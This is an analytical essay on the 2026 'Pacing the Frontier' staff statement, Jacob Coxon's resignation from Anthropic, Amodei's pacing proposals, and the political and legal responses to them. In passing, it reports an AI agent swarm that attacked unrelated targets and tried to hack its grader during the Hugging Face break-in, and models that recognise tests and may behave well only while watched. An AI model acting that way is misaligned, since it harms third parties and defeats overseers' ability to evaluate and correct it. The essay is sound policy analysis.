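The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI backed the statement at least partly as company strategy. It matched what their companies already said, and it called on the government to solve a problem that was becoming embarrassing after the Hugging Face break-in. Many of their staff probably agreed with it sincerely and risked little by signing. Courage better explains why people at Google and Meta signed under their own names, and why people such as Scholz criticised their own employer in the comments.

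### Does the statement serve the companies?

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the complaints made within two days of the statement: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. It said all of them had some merit.

Critics who suspected a commercial motive disagreed about what it was. Some of those described by Huxiu thought former leaders had fallen behind and wanted to change the rules. The timing gave this view some support, since Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly published weights, had just reached the frontier. In September, Karpf (2026) made nearly the opposite point about a later essay by Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If a company looks self-serving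 both when it is ahead and when it is behind, we can't learn much from its position in the race about whether it is right.

The details of a slowdown would make the signatories' motives easier to judge. A freeze that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leaders. Expensive tests that applied to small developers as well would benefit large ones. But a rule against using the newest models for AI research would hurt the leaders most, because they have the best models. The signatories left these details open, so their statement is compatible with both a selfish plan and an unselfish one. Companies could show that their plan was unselfish by supporting a version that would weaken their own position.

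There is reason to be cautious about OpenAI's support for the statement, because that week it also signed a letter, organised by Microsoft, in favour of openly published models. Nobody can recall these models once people have downloaded them, so AI development would be harder to pace if many were published. A company can consistently want both, as Altman says he does, but endorsing two popular letters required little sacrifice from OpenAI and committed it to nothing.

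Some people also suspect that warnings about powerful AI are advertisements for it. One anonymous signatory at Anthropic had met politicians who thought so. This terrified her, because people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself out of human control in two years or four. Advertising could help explain why a company endorses such a statement, but it doesn't explain well why this employee signed, since an anonymous signature brings no fame and a slowdown could reduce the value of her shares.

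Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. That objection is weaker against the staff statement, which gave the government the leading role, and Altman said he wanted the government to control both the tools and the decisions.

### Could the companies have started themselves?

Schulman signed the statement but wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Companies could do some of this without waiting for anyone, for example by publishing how much of their research was done by AI, letting outsiders inspect unreleased models, or working out how to prove to a rival that they had slowed down.

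Seven weeks later, Amodei (2026) conceded part of the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its promises and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Some forms of the second step raise the antitrust problem again, and Amodei wrote that they were legally difficult and would need government support.

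Altman told *Time* that OpenAI had decided to pace its own development after its research showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. So a company can slow down somewhat on its own. The criticism is right about openness and outside checks, which the companies could have offered in July along with their endorsements. It is much less convincing about a long slowdown, because if one company stopped alone, its rivals would keep developing AI as fast as they could.

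### Was it too weak?

Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and called it soft-pedalling, though he was glad it existed. He thought the opening sentence hid a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and others who put it above 90%. He wrote that engineers who disagreed this way about a bridge would close it, rather than begin a joint statement by saying that it could help to create dramatically better commutes.

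He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a reader might take it to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He saw little use in security measures or oversight once AI was rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

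On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, and that the organisers had been about as frank as they could be while getting that many people to sign. He defended the word "pace", which Soares disliked, because it separated the request from older calls for a pause or a shutdown.

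Whether the milder text was worth the extra signatures depends on what legislators need. If they need evidence that the subject is respectable, a thousand signatures on a mild text are probably more useful than fifty on a frank one. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog who sometimes talks to policymakers said that such public signals make it politically safer for them to act. But legislators can't learn from the mild text that some of the people building AI think it might kill everyone. The comments partly make up for this, but only for people who read as far as Edwards-Appell's.

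Another reader doubted that the statement would work at all. He pointed out that OpenAI's staff had succeeded in 2023 by pressuring their own board, whereas this statement tried to change the policy of a government that didn't want to give international bodies control over a military technology.

### Would pacing delay the benefits?

Thayer (2026) raised another objection in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*. He wanted companies to shift their focus from AI that improves itself to AI that cures disease. This is closer to the staff's position than the title suggests, since they were worried about automated AI research in particular and did not ask for limits on medical uses. A company that moved its computing power from self-improving AI to cancer research would also slow frontier AI development.

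The two can't be separated completely, however, because a more capable general model would probably be better at finding drugs, and delaying it could lead to more deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, feels this strongly and still concluded that companies must slow down. He argued that progress would seem fast even then, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger because researchers can finally learn something useful by studying today's models. His argument requires companies to spend the time on safety, since merely waiting would harm patients without benefiting anyone.

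The risks of a serious slowdown are financial as well as medical. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, so a slowdown could shrink the savings of even people who have never used a chatbot. A plan for a slowdown would do less damage, unless investors expected the government to carry it out.

### The political response

Altman was on Capitol Hill the day after the launch. He said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development, which goes further than the statement his company had just endorsed.

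Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the statement on 4 August. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) accurately described it as a request for tools to manage the rate of automated AI development, and added his own demand for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

Six days later Senator Bernie Sanders used the statement, whose signatories had asked for the ability to pause, to call for an actual pause. Sanders (2026) told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that they should pause because the top scientists at their companies had called for "a pause button", and warned that the Senate would act if they didn't. He also quoted promises to stop from all three companies, including one that Anthropic had made in 2023 and replaced in February. His letter shows how politicians can use a mild statement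 to support a stronger demand. Some signatories would have welcomed that, but Song and Sawyer presumably wouldn't.

On 3 September five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in turn asked the labs to act. One of them was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and outsiders would verify that they kept to it. The legislators did not see this as a replacement for laws or treaties. They thought AI was advancing faster than governments could act, and that the labs had "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to deal with a problem they had created.

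The staff had asked the government for help because companies couldn't slow down alone, while the legislators asked companies to act because governments were too slow. Both groups were partly right. A joint framework would mean that no company had to slow down by itself, but five state legislators can't protect it from federal antitrust law. The legislators also wanted labs not just to have an option for later, but to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

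White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other developers backed Amodei's proposals in mid-September, but that policymakers' reactions varied. China called the push for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. That is a bad sign for an international effort, though a government may denounce a proposal in public and still negotiate over it. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the Vice-President as saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them".

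The signatories addressed their request to the federal government. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and by early December his administration had not publicly committed to an international effort to build the tools the signatories wanted.

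## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the responses to it, from September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, six weeks after more than 1,100 AI employees signed the staff statement, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, unlike Jan Leike, who moved to a rival when he left OpenAI in 2024.

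### What Coxon gave up

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview the next day for *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said that staff had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, so he left with none. If he had stayed another two months, he would have received his first shares shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November.

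He gave this as a reason to believe him, saying "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to people who think warnings about powerful AI are advertisements for it. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to stay quiet, because a slowdown across the industry would probably make shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic less valuable. His shares could in principle gain value if he drove customers away from Anthropic, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

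### His claims and his evidence

Coxon made claims about the danger of AI, how the two companies behave and what his colleagues believe. His evidence for these claims varied a lot.

He mostly cited public evidence of the danger. He told Mills that the summer's break-ins by AI models had made it evident, and that it was now "just a daily fact" that models recognise when they are being tested. That matters because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its developer would see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests, underestimating the real rate tenfold.

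That is a reason to distrust reassuring test results, but neither it nor the break-ins, which hurt nobody, help much in estimating how likely extinction is. According to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon also said the development of AI didn't look that different from *The Terminator*. The comparison isn't evidence for what he fears, though it may help viewers picture it.

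Coxon's claim about the companies' conduct is the hardest to assess. He wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, but told Mills a day later that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people inside Anthropic justify pressing on.

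These statements are consistent if Coxon thinks the race itself is irresponsible, however careful each company is. Stanciuc understood him this way. By her account, he thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake, and he thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such a technology. On this reading, he was making a moral judgment about a situation everyone could see, not revealing misconduct. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he named no broken law and no specific danger from a particular model, so he probably had nothing to report under California's SB 53.

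Coxon wrote that people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He was better placed to know this than outsiders, who can't easily check what researchers say to each other in private, and he could compare both companies because he had worked at each. But "could" applies to a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance, and Coxon did not say how many of his colleagues were closer to 50%.

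### How people still at Anthropic replied

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed part of Coxon's account. Stanciuc quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's words most naturally mean the next ten years. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post published that week, shortened the period in Hubinger's estimate to "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but his estimate can't simply be quoted as support for Coxon's deadline.

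Hubinger's estimate is also a personal judgment, with no calculation that others could repeat. His account of Anthropic's alignment work is more useful, because he runs much of that work and knows its present state far better than he knows the future. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. Joe Carlsmith had written much the same when he joined Anthropic ten months earlier, but few people outside the field noticed.

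Other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". After that, Anthropic could hardly punish an employee for agreeing too. Employees at rival companies didn't have that protection, though Aidan Clark, a vice-president at OpenAI, also wondered publicly that month whether things were moving too fast.

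paddo concluded from Amodei's reply that the disagreement had never been about the facts. This goes a little too far. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the end of November, he wrote that the risks could never be zero but that the right choices could make them "very small". He thought it was possible to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at more than 10%, with no plan in hand, may not share his confidence that people will make those choices. So Amodei and his more worried staff may well disagree about the size of the danger as well as what to do about it.

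### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the evening after he posted it, according to Mills. paddo counted 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. Views count the times a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read it, but newspapers and television also covered it. Local papers such as Long Island's *Newsday* ran Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) the next day.

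Leike was much better known than Coxon and had led a team at the centre of the subject. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers an explanation for the response to Coxon's resignation. He argues that years of warnings about AI risk had little lasting effect on public opinion, but that in 2026 the Hugging Face break-in and mathematical breakthroughs such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result made people readier to react to a fairly ordinary resignation. Live Science dates the Navier–Stokes announcement to 8 September, the day Coxon resigned.

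Lambert also thinks that fear attracts attention, and he was uneasy that the public had latched on to some of the most extreme views of the risk, in which mass extinction is moderately likely, rather than milder ones.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because other people publicly explained their resignations that year. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with an open letter in which he wrote that the world was "in peril" from several crises at once. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in *The New York Times*. Sharma's letter was vaguer than Coxon's posts, and Hitzig's complaint was about something less frightening. Both resigned before the summer's break-ins, which fits Lambert's explanation.

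Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October, when conditions were presumably still favorable for a protest like Coxon's. Their main concern was Google's military work, and their resignations had not changed the company's deal with the Pentagon by the end of the month. The comparison with Coxon is rough, because the Pentagon would have had to accept any change. Still, it suggests that Coxon's message mattered as well as his timing. He said that the people building AI think it might kill everyone, which people can understand without background knowledge, and a senior colleague confirmed it within a day.

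### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had to improve its models more slowly, and that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, because models were increasingly helping to build their successors.

The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei argued that the damage was small only because the agents weren't very capable. In six to twelve months, he said, an equally misaligned but more powerful swarm might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every company should behave as if the accident had happened to it.

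He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree. Studying them for those dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, he argued, so researchers could make good use of extra time. This argument is reasonable for alignment research but weaker against people who wanted a pause in 2023 so that governments could prepare, since legislatures can write laws before models misbehave.

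Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first of the three steps he proposed, which was to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and asked governments to require other companies to give the same access.

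Evaluators can make a later promise to slow down believable. In the assurance game, an evaluator inside a rival's offices could give a company the confidence it needs before it slows. This step doesn't slow anyone down by itself, because an evaluator can report that a company is going too fast but can't make it stop.

The limits on speed came in the second step, which depended on Anthropic's rivals agreeing to them. Because such an agreement may break antitrust law, Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies had nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver. The third step, coordination with authoritarian countries, was up to governments.

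Coxon had complained that companies were racing towards a technology they had no right to develop on their own authority. Amodei's reply partly addressed this, since he wanted governments involved and thought society must have a say in how people use AI. But he said that pacing didn't mean halting training, and Anthropic would keep building whether or not governments got involved.

### The replies of Altman and Musk

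Sam Altman replied the same day, in a post that the blogger Manton Reece reproduces. He agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, called outside evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, also responded favourably, according to Karpf.

Agreement of this kind commits a developer to little. Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, and announced xAI that July. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) cautioned that nobody yet knew how far the companies would accept new limits or checks. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between major labs on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.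 One was the stock market. Karpf observes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to list its shares.

Altman's promise to provide evaluators is at least specific enough to check. OpenAI's relations with METR have since become harder to judge, because in October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face audit, for reasons the two sides dispute.

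### The antitrust lawsuit

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI within about a week of the executives' agreement, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

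The case looks difficult to win on those statements alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs making such a claim must allege facts that suggest an agreement, since rivals can behave alike without one. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he didn't think he had an agreement yet. The only thing Altman clearly promised to match was the use of evaluators, which doesn't limit what either company produces. But even a weak lawsuit costs money, and if it gets past its early stages, the plaintiffs' lawyers gain access to internal messages. A lawsuit also gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less about slowing down.

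Some critics thought the companies didn't need the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington showed real leadership. They have a point about talks on testing and security, since rivals in many industries set safety standards together. Their argument is weaker for agreed limits on development, which look much more like the agreements to restrict output that antitrust law is meant to prevent. A waiver that covered only such limits, under government supervision, would be harder to abuse than a general exemption.

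### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, he and six AI companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, writing in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the government took up the part of Amodei's plan that didn't slow anyone down. An audit may catch a company that breaks its own rules, but a company can pass every audit however fast it develops AI.

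On the third step, Amodei welcomed the government's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced around a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis between the two countries. It doesn't commit either country to slowing down, but officials who use it would get practice in telling each other uncomfortable things about AI, which they would need for any later agreement.

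### What had changed by December

Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November, eleven weeks after the first. He again called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but added some limits that Anthropic would adopt alone. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the details. The table compares the main proposals with what had happened by early December.

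| Proposal | What had happened |
| --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | They had begun work |
| Limits agreed between companies | Amodei was still calling for them, now through a law |
| Coordination with China | Moves towards an incident hotline, but no limit on development |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic adopted 14 days, and proposed 60 to 90 days for the law |
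| Slower training | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January |
| A federal law on frontier AI | Members of Congress had proposed several, and passed none |

The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted makes little difference at present. If a company takes six months to build a model, two weeks is a short delay, and its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The wait would matter more if AI started to improve itself very quickly, because it limits how many times a year a new model can help to build its successor. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's limit would therefore prevent AI from going through dozens of generations in a few weeks, but would still allow changes much faster than any government could follow. The AI Futures Project had suggested that models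 be about nine months old before companies use them for research, which would allow roughly one round a year.

The six-week delay is a small but real slowdown. It applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Companies also postpone training runs for ordinary reasons, such as late chip deliveries, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice, though the embedded evaluators could find out. Neither measure prevents Anthropic from releasing a finished model, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that everything was now happening faster.

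Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that Monday, at $98.85. This suggests that a company can announce a modest slowdown without frightening its shareholders, but one morning's price is poor evidence. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have expected a bigger delay.

Amodei also said a federal law should contain five things: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. He wanted federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and said that complying with them shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness. This was a welcome change from an Anthropic draft bill that had leaked earlier in the autumn. Mowshowitz had judged in October that the draft would override so much state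 law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

The commentator Mowshowitz was pleased with both of those positions, but not with the reasoning behind the rest. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objected to Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks that even the industry's best practices are woefully inadequate, so the extra speed isn't worth it. The disagreement depends on how much better rivals behave when Anthropic is first rather than a close second. Amodei's main evidence is stories about recruiting. In these, candidates tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted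 them, and those companies then take an interest. That interest might lead a company to publish a safety report, but it seems unlikely to make one accept a six-month delay.

Congress was further behind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Amodei had warned in September of a catastrophic swarm within six to twelve months.

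### How much was due to Coxon

Most of these ideas were older than Coxon's posts, though much of this followed them within weeks. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. The staff statement had introduced the term "pacing" in July, and OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in August. State legislators had asked the labs for a joint framework five days before Coxon resigned. Altman wrote on 12 September that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

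The two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind, faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, also came before the resignation. Coxon named the break-ins among his reasons for alarm, so the same events probably pushed both men in the same direction. Some of what looks like Coxon's influence on Amodei may therefore be due to the summer's accidents. However, a chief executive is unlikely to write that he changed company policy because of a viral post, since executives have a motive to credit events rather than a critic.

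The most plausible effect was on the essay's timing. Tens of millions of people had just heard that Anthropic's own staff thought AI might kill everyone, and its chief executive had agreed, so he needed to tell them what he would do about it. Four days is a short time to invent a three-stage plan, but enough to finish one already under way. A dated early draft of the essay would settle much of the question.

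The resignation may have influenced voters and politicians more than AI companies, which already knew what Coxon told them. The White House accord and the bills followed a month of news coverage about extinction, but that doesn't show that anyone in Washington acted because of the coverage. The government's response was also not the one Coxon wanted.

### Leaving and staying

The concern that a worried researcher who leaves will be replaced by someone less careful, which Hirschman had about organisations in general, applies less to Coxon. He worked on pretraining, which makes models stronger, so his departure took nothing away from safety research and at most slightly slowed Anthropic's progress. After four months, he probably also had little influence over how the company was run.

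The opposite view is that only leaving gets attention. Hubinger presumably already believed on 7 September what he wrote a day or two later, but hardly anyone outside the field had asked him for his views. More than 1,300 people had signed the staff statement, some with comments as alarming as Coxon's, and many newspapers had missed its point. A resignation is easier to report and harder to dismiss as company strategy.

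But Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed would have remained one former employee's opinion if Hubinger had not confirmed it. Hubinger's confirmation carried weight because he still ran alignment science at Anthropic. If he had resigned too, reporters would have had two outside critics and no senior employee to say they were right. Evaluators will also learn more from a company that still employs people who want to tell them what is wrong.

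Later resignations also cannot count on the same audience. Coxon's was a surprise, and journalists will probably be less interested in the tenth researcher who leaves with a similar warning. That researcher might attract more notice with something new to report, such as a promise the company had broken or a test it had skipped. Coxon had seen nothing like that in his four months at Anthropic, and someone who stays longer is more likely to see such things.
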